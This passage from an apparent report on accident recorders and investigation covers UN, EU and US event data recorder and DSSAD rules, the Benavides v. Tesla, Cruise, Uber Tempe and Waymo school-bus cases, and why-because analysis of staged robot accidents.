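| Trigger | 8 km/h change in 150 milliseconds, or a restraint fires | The same | Also when a device that protects pedestrians is activated, such as a pop-up bonnet |

The UN recorder must have room for at least three events. It locks the record of any crash in which an airbag fired, so that later events cannot overwrite it. The owner cannot switch the recorder off. The regulation leaves out sound, video, location, the driver's identity, the car's identification number, and the date and time. An investigator must therefore use other evidence to show that a record belongs to a particular crash. One clue is the number of times someone had switched the car on.

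Two of the items are easy to misread when software is driving. "Brake" means the driver pressed the pedal, and "accelerator" means the acceleration the driver requested. If an automated system braked hard, the record could show a car slowing sharply with the brake "off".

The trigger also misses some serious accidents. If a 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the car loses 75 ÷ 1,875 of its speed, or 2 km/h, far below the threshold. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, written for the British government, give this gap as a reason to record automated driving separately. The pop-up bonnet trigger helps only on cars with such a bonnet.

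### Cost and delay

US rules would have required the longer recording in every new car with a recorder from September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the requirement after carmakers objected. A quarter of each large manufacturer's cars must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per car, but suppliers said the work was harder than that suggests. The recorder holds data in temporary memory before writing it to permanent storage, and a crash can cut the power before it finishes. A longer record may therefore need a larger power reserve, a new circuit board and new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that more than 99% of vehicles already had recorders and needed only minor software changes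 and a little more memory.

NHTSA had little leverage to prevent the wait until 2031, although a couple of dollars per car seems a poor reason for it. The agency's rule does not require cars to have a recorder and applies only to those that do. The carmakers' association had warned that some companies might switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA also could not say how many lives better data would save.

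The European Union has required event data recorders (EDRs) in new car models since July 2022, according to the EUDARTS Group, and in all new cars since July 2024. The EU's rule, published on EUR-Lex, also requires protection against manipulation and a standard connection for reading the data. China has required EDRs in new passenger car models since 2022, under its own standard, GB 39732-2020.

The UN recorder will probably get the faster rate too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows these negotiations, a UN working group adopted ten readings a second in March 2026 over the car industry's objections. The change is still a draft, with proposed dates from 2029 to 2033.

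### What a DSSAD logs

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver has to take over when the system asks. Every car with such a system must have a DSSAD, and the system cannot switch on unless the DSSAD is working. The version of the regulation that also allows lane changes, published by UNECE, requires an entry for each of these events:

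| Event | Detail |
|---|---|
| System switched on | |
| System switched off | By the driver's off switch, or because the driver steered, accelerated or braked |
| Request for the driver to take over | Planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver absent or unbelted, system failure, or driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
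| Minimum risk manoeuvre | The system begins to bring the car to a safe stop |
| Collision | Collision detected, or the EDR triggered |
| Severe failure | Of the system or of the vehicle |
| Lane change | Start, end or abandonment |
| Deliberate crossing of a lane marking | Start and end |

The car can discard the entries for ordinary lane changes unless an emergency, a collision or an override follows within seconds. Each entry has a code, a reason where one applies, the date, and the time to within one second. It must also be possible to identify the software version that was running, but the draft format for the ethical black box does not provide for this. The regulation does not set how many entries the DSSAD must hold, but UN negotiators have considered 2,500, which would cover about six months of use.

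### One crash in two records

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway under automated lane keeping, and its driver is watching a film. A van has broken down in the lane ahead, and the system asks the driver to take over. Seven seconds later she grabs the wheel, which switches the system off, and two seconds after that she brakes. The car hits the van at about 50 km/h.

| Time | What happened | EDR (UN version) | DSSAD |
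|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:08 | System asks driver to take over | Nothing, as this is too early | Takeover request, unplanned event |
| 14:05:15 | Driver steers | Steering angle changes | System off, driver steered |
| 14:05:17 | Driver brakes | Brake on, speed starts to fall from 100 km/h | Nothing |
| 14:05:19 | Car hits van | Change in speed, airbag times | Collision, EDR triggered |

The original US recorder would show speed and braking but might not show steering, which is optional. Without the DSSAD, an investigator might conclude that an inattentive driver had braked too late. The DSSAD shows that the system was driving until four seconds before the impact. Its record of how much warning she had is less precise. If each timestamp can be off by a second, she responded between five and nine seconds after the request.

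Neither record shows whether the "unplanned event" was the van or something else, such as a patch of faded lane markings. The records also don't show whether the software recognised the van or mistook it for a sign above the road, or why it held 100 km/h for seven seconds while it waited for her. If that information exists, it is in the manufacturer's logs.

### The UN rules for fully automated driving

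UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. There are two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a binding regulation, numbered 185 in draft. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to this regulation, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States belongs to the other treaty. If it votes for the parallel text, NHTSA has to begin considering an American rule but does not have to adopt one.

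These rules require a more extensive DSSAD that saves continuous data around a collision, including the car's movements and information from its sensors, as well as a list of events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction agreed in April that requires camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. The negotiators also agreed on a definition of "detected objects", so the record should show some of what the software had recognised.

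In the motorway crash, the images would show the van, and the list of objects would probably show whether the software had detected the van. But the takeover request came 11 seconds before the impact, so the images would start too late to show what prompted the request. The data would still not explain why the software acted as it did. The working group left near misses to a second phase, although Chen and Hynd wanted data that would help explain them. In February the group had failed to agree on whether the storage should be fire-resistant.

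China's standard for recording automated driving, GB 44497-2024, took effect sooner, on 1 January 2026. It covers the car's surroundings and the people inside, as well as the vehicle and its software.

A separate proposal for UN Regulation 160 concerns driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road throughout. Some of these systems give warnings in stages. In one sequence that British officials took from an American investigation, the first two stages alone lasted 13 seconds, so a five-second record would miss most of them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* lists a request to record distraction warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision and drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before.

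### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h, ran off the end of the road at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

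A few minutes after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a single file of camera video and data from Autopilot and the car's other systems. It then deleted its own copy. After that, as far as anyone outside Tesla knew, the only usable copy was on the company's servers.

The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator asked Tesla for the car's data. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and advised him what to put in a letter instead. Tesla's reply did not include the snapshot. He also took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, they asked for the Autopilot data, and Tesla maintained for years that it did not have the file.

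The plaintiffs' experts had meanwhile copied the memory chips of the Autopilot computer. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's pointer to it. In 2024 a hacker working with the experts recovered the snapshot's contents, name and checksum. They also found evidence that Tesla's server had received the snapshot. Tesla then located the file on its own system. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy with the data but had not deliberately hidden it.

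The file mattered because it supported a different account of the crash from the EDR data. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. An ordinary EDR records that pedal, so EDR data alone make the crash look like the driver's fault, as Tesla argued. The plaintiffs used the snapshot to argue that Autopilot had detected the parked car and a person beside it but had not warned McGee. They also used map data from the car to argue that Tesla allowed Autopilot on a stretch of road that its own software marked as unsuitable.

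On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67%. It valued the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. It asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence about the missing data had prejudiced the jury. She refused in February 2026.

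The jury had to decide whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers, so the verdict does not establish that Tesla concealed the file. The court record does show that recovering the file depended heavily on luck, because someone had preserved the damaged computer for five years and the deleted file was still readable. An outsider who had held the file's fingerprint (see the previous section) since 2019 could have shown at once that the file existed.

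### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

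Cruise's staff had video of all this within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash.

Accounts of those meetings differ. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the vehicle first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. It heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. It also concluded that Cruise's staff had not described the dragging aloud. The law firm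 found no proof that they had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

The written reports are less open to dispute. NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes of automated vehicles, and Cruise's first reports did not mention the dragging.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stops driverless operations nationwide two days later |
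| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigns |
| June 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits to federal prosecutors that it filed a false report to influence an investigation, and pays $500,000 |
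| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The fines were small for a company of that size. Losing its permits and regulators' trust harmed it far more, though General Motors also gave the expense of the business and growing competition as reasons for closing it.

An EDR would have been no use here, because hitting a pedestrian at about 30 km/h would, by the same calculation as before, have changed the vehicle's speed by little more than 1 km/h. A DSSAD of the kind in Regulation 157 would probably have logged a detected collision followed by a minimum risk manoeuvre. The DMV could have learned from those two entries that the vehicle had moved after the impact, provided it could read them without going through Cruise.

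They would not have explained why it moved. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent worked that out from Cruise's internal logs. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the vehicle's side, after which it was programmed to pull over.

### Who should hold the data, and who should read it

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an EDR belongs to the vehicle's owner or, for a leased car, the person leasing it. Others need that person's consent, a court order or one of a few other exceptions, such as safety research that does not identify anyone. The Act covers only the EDR, so it gives owners no claim to more revealing records such as Tesla's collision snapshot. Benavides and Angulo did not own the car in any case.

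Manufacturers object to wider access mainly on the grounds of cost and trade secrets. The cost argument is weak for a few seconds of EDR data but stronger for continuous video from a whole fleet. In 2025 Tesla asked a federal court to stop NHTSA from releasing crash details to the *Washington Post*, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked. They could well do so, but buyers and safety researchers would like to know the same thing. A company has a better claim to secrecy for the design of its neural networks than for whether the car detected a pedestrian.

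Privacy advocates worry that a record made for safety will become a record of how people drive, where they go and who was in the car. A member of the public commenting on NHTSA's delay asked for clear limits on third-party access. The agency replied that its rule does not require any data that identifies people, and that the recorder overwrites everything except crashes. That answer is fair for an EDR, but it would be inadequate for 14 seconds of street images or ten minutes of drowsiness warnings.

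Owners also have reason to worry about tampering. An IEEE group told NHTSA that anyone with access to a car's diagnostic port might copy or delete crash data. It wanted NHTSA to adopt IEEE 1616.1, a standard for DSSADs that locks the data with encrypted keys while preserving access for the owner and others with a legal right to see it. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule under discussion. Such a lock protects the record in the car from thieves and from drivers who want to erase it, but it doesn't affect logs on the manufacturer's servers.

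EU rules on EDRs put privacy first, which makes the recorders less useful. The data must be anonymous, and national authorities can have it only for accident research and analysis. Regulation 157 also protects privacy. Where national law requires it, anyone who downloads DSSAD entries with the EDR data sees only how long before the crash each event happened, without dates or times, though this is enough to show whether the driver or the system was in control. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products, including cars, a right to the data those products generate and lets them share it with others, such as insurers. But it excludes information that the manufacturer has inferred from the raw data, and a carmaker might argue that this exclusion covers the software's interpretation of an object in the road.

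Insurers want access to the data because they pay first. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when a car that was driving itself causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But the manufacturer holds the evidence the insurer needs to do so. In 2017, British insurers asked for a standard set of data covering 30 seconds before an accident and 15 seconds after it. Chen and Hynd expect the DSSAD to establish whether the system was driving, and in Great Britain proof that it was would make the company responsible for the system liable instead of the person in the car. Manufacturers also have to tell Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency how to download the DSSAD's data and how long the car keeps it. Insurers also have a commercial interest in the data, which could help them raise a customer's premium or reject a claim.

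Safety agencies have the strongest case for access to all recorded data, because they look for faults that could hurt other people. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard from an engineering society, notes that when nobody is driving, the automated system may hold the only first-hand record of a collision. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that cars with automated controls record enough data to show what both the driver and the system had done, in a form that federal investigators could readily use. NHTSA's 2026 rule still leaves the DSSAD to be addressed separately later.

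The parties' interests conflict less than they seem to, because they do not all need the same data. An owner or insurer can settle most questions about whether the driver or the system was in control with a dozen DSSAD entries, which reveal almost nothing about the software. An agency needs the images and internal logs, but can keep them confidential. Custody is the harder problem. Tesla and Cruise each had the decisive data within hours, but the people who needed it depended on the company to disclose that it existed and hand over all of it. A rule could require the car to send a regulator a list of its crash files, with their digital fingerprints, at the same moment as it sends the files to the manufacturer. The list would disclose no trade secrets and very little about the driver. No recorder rule in force in the United States or Europe requires such a list.

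## From recorded data to the causes of an accident

Even if a company hands over every file about a crash, investigators still have to work out what caused it. They ask what happened, why it happened, and what would stop it from happening again. Data from a good recorder can establish much of what happened. Why it happened is harder to establish, because the causes usually extend beyond the machine.

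Winfield and colleagues recommend looking at the whole system using the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. A system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, training, management decisions and regulation. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An investigator who finds a broken alarm also asks who chose it, who approved it, and why nobody noticed that it had stopped working.

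### Why-because analysis

To find the causes of robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues propose why-because analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines. It has five steps:

1. Gather the evidence, including witness statements, the recorder's data, physical traces and information about the setting.
2. Settle the facts. Witnesses can be mistaken, so the team looks for recorded or physical evidence of anything important they say.
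3. List the causes of each event. The list includes "unevents", which are things that should have happened but did not, such as an alarm.
4. Draw the why-because graph. The accident goes at the top, its immediate causes go below it, and their causes go below them. A line joins each cause to its effect.
5. Test each link by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. If it would, the link is wrong. The team also checks that the causes below each effect are together enough to produce it. If they are not, a cause is missing.

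The test in step 5 follows the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation. The investigator imagines a world without the supposed cause, but otherwise as similar as possible to the real one, and asks whether the effect would still occur. This takes judgement, because nobody can rerun the accident. But the test forces the team to state each claim precisely enough for others to dispute it.

### The investigation of Rose's accident

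Winfield and colleagues apply the method to Rose's fall. Their fictional investigation team photographs her flat, examines the robot, and interviews Rose, her neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the retirement complex. Rose's doctor reports that she has arthritis and has become more forgetful.

The team learns that Rose had not put on her fall bracelet that day. After the fall, she was too weak to be heard from more than two metres away. The cleaner had wiped the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex required every week for infection control.

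The ethical black box holds data from the previous 24 hours, which reveal things that no witness could have told the team:

- The robot had been losing its connection to the home hub on and off all that time, and the connection was down when Rose fell.
- Its camera and other navigation sensors were producing erroneous data.
- It had not detected a fall.
- It had asked aloud for help with its connection several times.

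The bad sensor data may also explain why the paramedic saw the robot moving around with no apparent purpose. The team concludes that the disinfectant "almost certainly" damaged the sensors. That is plausible, but the only evidence is that the cleaner wiped the robot every week and that its sensors gave wrong readings. A laboratory could settle this by examining one of the sensors.

The graph has two accidents at the top, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to get something from a high cupboard and slipped. She would have fallen even if the robot had been working perfectly, so the robot did not cause the fall.

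The missing alarm is more complicated, because there were four ways for the robot to learn that Rose needed help:

| Route | Why it failed | Result if only this had worked |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hears Rose call | She was too weak, and the robot was too far away | No alarm, because the robot could not send one without the hub |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had probably damaged them | No alarm, for the same reason |
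| Rose's bracelet sends a signal | She was not wearing it | No alarm, because the signal goes through the hub |
| Sensors around the flat detect the fall | Their data go through the hub | Probably an alarm, because the robot would have been connected |

The robot needed the hub both to receive information and to call for help. The design amounts to this rule:

alarm = hub connection AND (voice OR robot's sensors OR bracelet OR flat's sensors)

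If the hub connection is missing, there is no alarm, however many of the other parts work. This is why it mattered most.

The lost connection passes the test as a cause of the missing alarm. If the connection had held, the flat's sensors would have reported the fall and the robot could have called for help, so the alarm would probably have gone out. The forgotten bracelet fails the test because, with the connection down, its signal would not have reached the robot even if Rose had worn it, and there would still have been no alarm.

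This result could mislead a careless team into overlooking the bracelet and the damaged sensors. Neither made a difference on the day, but either could matter the next time someone falls. Giving each route its own branch in the graph avoids this problem. The forgotten bracelet then appears as a reason why the bracelet sent no signal, and the team can still recommend a remedy.

The test of the hub connection also assumes that the robot could have detected a fall using only data from the flat, but Winfield and colleagues describe the robot's own sensors as working "together with" that data. If the robot needed both, restoring the connection might not have been enough, and the team would have to test the two faults as a pair.

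Based on the graph, the team's most important recommendation is a backup connection through the mobile phone network. Next, a robot that loses its connection should alert a maintenance engineer instead of asking Rose for help, and the hub should be able to make an emergency call by itself when someone presses the bracelet. More sensitive microphones, a daily reminder to wear the bracelet and no longer using the disinfectant are lower priorities. This order makes sense, because reminding Rose would have changed nothing that afternoon.

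### Mock accidents with volunteers

The developers of the ethical black box wanted to know whether real investigators could do this with a real robot's data. They began online during the pandemic. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews in which volunteers imagined finding Rose on the floor and then gave evidence as witnesses. In this version Rose also had bruises on her legs, as if the robot had driven into her. The researchers asked volunteers to imagine the scene partly because they did not know how much a realistic accident would upset people.

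They then staged the accident in a Bristol laboratory with a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. In the pilot in April 2022, five colleagues played the resident, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. Only the one playing the resident knew the whole plot. Two investigators who knew nothing about it examined the flat and the robot's data and interviewed everyone. On his blog, Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, despite some unreliable testimony, but he leaves out the details to avoid spoiling the plot for later volunteers. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the research project that organised the trials, different investigators also succeeded at the full event that July. Neither account explains how much the data contributed.

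The second trial, in June 2023, concerned a girl who became addicted to her robot dog and was then distressed when a software virus changed its behaviour. RoboTIPS staged only the investigation, because it would have been wrong to simulate psychological harm to a child. The investigators used witness statements and the recorder's data to find out why the dog's behaviour had changed.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the third trial much more fully. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, and this one helps the arms lift up to 6 kilograms. In the story, Paul wears it to put boxes on high shelves in a warehouse while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls, hurts his back and goes home. Paul's manager tells him to take a break, but he carries on alone, and a box falls on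 his face. A second supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

Volunteers acted this out in February 2024 without a script to memorise. To keep the wearer safe, the organisers cut the exoskeleton's power while he was not moving a box, then paused the action and helped him to the floor. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They interviewed the witnesses and a representative of the manufacturer, then studied the log, in which the recorder had saved 12 values every second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

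The witnesses disagreed about both accidents:

| Question | Witnesses | Log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denied it. | The exoskeleton's arms did not move at the time, but a fault had lost the muscle readings | Perhaps not (low confidence) |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding. His manager thought he was upset and had made a wrong movement. | Every reading dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power (high confidence) |

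The investigators were right to be cautious about the scuffle. The muscle readings were missing, and a shove can take less than a second, so it could fall between two log entries. Paul could also have pushed with his shoulder or body without bending his elbows.

They were also right about the loss of power, which the organisers had caused. Winfield and colleagues call the log "clear and unambiguous", but it was weaker evidence than that suggests, since they also report that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, the stiff arm and Paul's own account also pointed to a power failure.

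The investigators recommended that co-workers keep a minimum distance from the wearer and that workers be required to obey an instruction to stop. They also wanted a design that does not freeze under load when the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team and asked for software to plot or replay it, which IEEE 7001 requires at level 5 for investigators. Afterwards, they thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also saw a danger in doing so, because a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened.

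Staged accidents are useful because the organisers know the cause and can check the investigators' conclusions against it. They can also find faults in the recorder before anyone gets hurt. Nobody planned for the muscle readings to be missing, but the team learned from the gap.

The trials cannot show how much a recorder improves investigations, because no second team worked on the same accident without the data. Webb and colleagues also point out that repeating the same scenario would produce a different log, because a robot's behaviour depends on the people around it. The witnesses had no job, reputation or compensation to protect, and the manufacturer was helpful. The investigators were also unusually well prepared. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, credits Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, with leading all three investigations. Macrae had also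 helped write the framework that the trials were testing.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's actions from its log. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when it first detected the woman, some 350 feet (107 metres) away.

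| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
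| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The software detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. An alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

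Investigators used the log to identify several design choices. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions every time it reclassified the object. As a result, it repeatedly treated the woman as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they often encountered people doing so.

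When an emergency required hard braking, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case it was a false alarm. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

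The NTSB tested several of these links in much the same way, though it did not draw a why-because graph. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, also found that a standard car of the same model avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

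The one-second wait is harder to judge. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. On that road, it could brake at 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. If the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to engage, the car would have reached the point of impact at about 30 km/h, perhaps after the woman had walked clear. Under the test, the wait might therefore count as a cause of her death but not of the collision, so investigators have to decide exactly which event goes at the top of the graph.

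Other records contradicted what the operator told investigators. She said that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the automated system's status, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Footage from a camera facing her showed that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down at where she had put the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

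Investigators needed interviews and company documents to learn why Uber had relied on one person to prevent a crash, because the log, cameras and phone records could not show this. Each car had carried two operators until the autumn before the crash, when Uber removed the second so that it could run more cars. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Although Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year, supervisors seldom watched the video they had of operators, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's.

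The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. This ranking is open to question, because the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and cited research showing that they get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Winfield and colleagues mention Elish's term for such cases, a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure only partly under their control. A why-because graph shows which causes were necessary but does not rank them.

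The investigation also depended on Uber's cooperation. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against data from Volvo's recording modules, and the two agreed. But those modules did not record how Uber's system classified objects, so the NTSB had only Uber's data for the most revealing part of the sequence.

Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when this could only make a crash less severe. It also brought back the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car stopped in time.

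### A Waymo car and a school bus

More recent investigations have had to include people who were far from the vehicle. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. Nobody was hurt.

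If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, so the wrong answer looks like a cause. But that leaves open what the assistant could see, how much time and training they had, and why the car needed the assistant's answer. Similar incidents had happened before, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update a month earlier. The bus had its own cameras, so at least some of the evidence need not come from Waymo.

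The NTSB published these preliminary findings in March without a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* also lists a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child. NHTSA, which opened its own inquiry, notes that the child had run out from behind a double-parked car and that Waymo reported minor injuries.

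### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The operator in Tempe had good reason to give a misleading account, because she could lose her job or be prosecuted if she told the truth. Safety investigators try to reduce that pressure by separating their work from decisions about fault. Under its regulations, the NTSB holds fact-finding proceedings with "no formal issues and no adverse parties". American law also bars the use of the agency's reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

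Airlines apply the same principle to minor incidents. According to Winfield and colleagues, safety-critical companies often have a safety team separate from operations, and managers generally cannot discipline staff on the basis of what they tell that team. Airlines and hospitals each carry out hundreds or thousands of these smaller investigations a year, many of them into near misses, and most take days or weeks.

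The separation does not protect anyone from a parallel police investigation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death in Tempe, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Someone who expects to be prosecuted may therefore say little to safety investigators. A report that blames nobody can also seem evasive to victims.

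Lawyers ask different questions. A safety investigator can recommend a backup connection for Rose's robot without deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent to leave it out. A court would have to decide that, or whether the robot was defective, and would also ask what harm resulted. The robot did not cause Rose's fall, so her claim against the manufacturer would probably cover only the extra time she spent on the floor and any injury that the delay made worse. If several parties were at fault, the court might have to assign each a percentage of the responsibility, as the jury did in Benavides v. Tesla, and a why-because graph does not provide those percentages.

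Lawyers also need evidence that stands up to challenge: the original log, proof that nobody has altered it, and an expert whom the other side can question. In the United States, they can generally use the NTSB's factual material, but not its conclusions about cause. The separation therefore works best if both processes can use the recorder's data, but only the safety investigation can use the statements people give to its investigators.

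### Who may investigate

The NTSB investigates road crashes as well as air accidents, so it could apply its long experience with recorders to automated cars. By 2020 it had examined five crashes involving automated cars, according to Winfield and colleagues. The NTSB can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can order a recall, which is one reason both agencies often look at the same incident.

The companies involved take part in NTSB investigations. Waymo is a party to both 2026 investigations, alongside the school district in Austin and the police in Santa Monica. Investigators need a company's engineers to explain its software, but the company has a stake in the result.

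In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for special inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They will have powers to enter premises and demand information, so they should depend less on a company's goodwill than the police officer who asked Tesla for its data. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

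Home robots have no equivalent. Winfield and colleagues suggest that someone could report a robot accident in a care home to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces. They doubt that either regulator has the expertise to investigate it, and recommend that both set up specialist branches and start counting robot accidents and near misses.

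They would give each investigation an independent leader with experience of accidents, plus independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them. The team would also include a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. In Rose's case, the manager would come from the complex that told the cleaner to disinfect the robot, and the engineer from the company that made every alarm depend on one hub. The team would need their knowledge, but they should have no say in the conclusions.

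If a robot injures someone in a private home, the family may have nobody to call except the manufacturer. Winfield and colleagues therefore want every robot to carry a clear label showing its make and model and the manufacturer's contact details.

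## Recording and investigating software agents

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database. Agents, like robots, cause accidents, but they leave no damaged machine to examine, so investigators have to learn almost everything about an agent's actions from logs.

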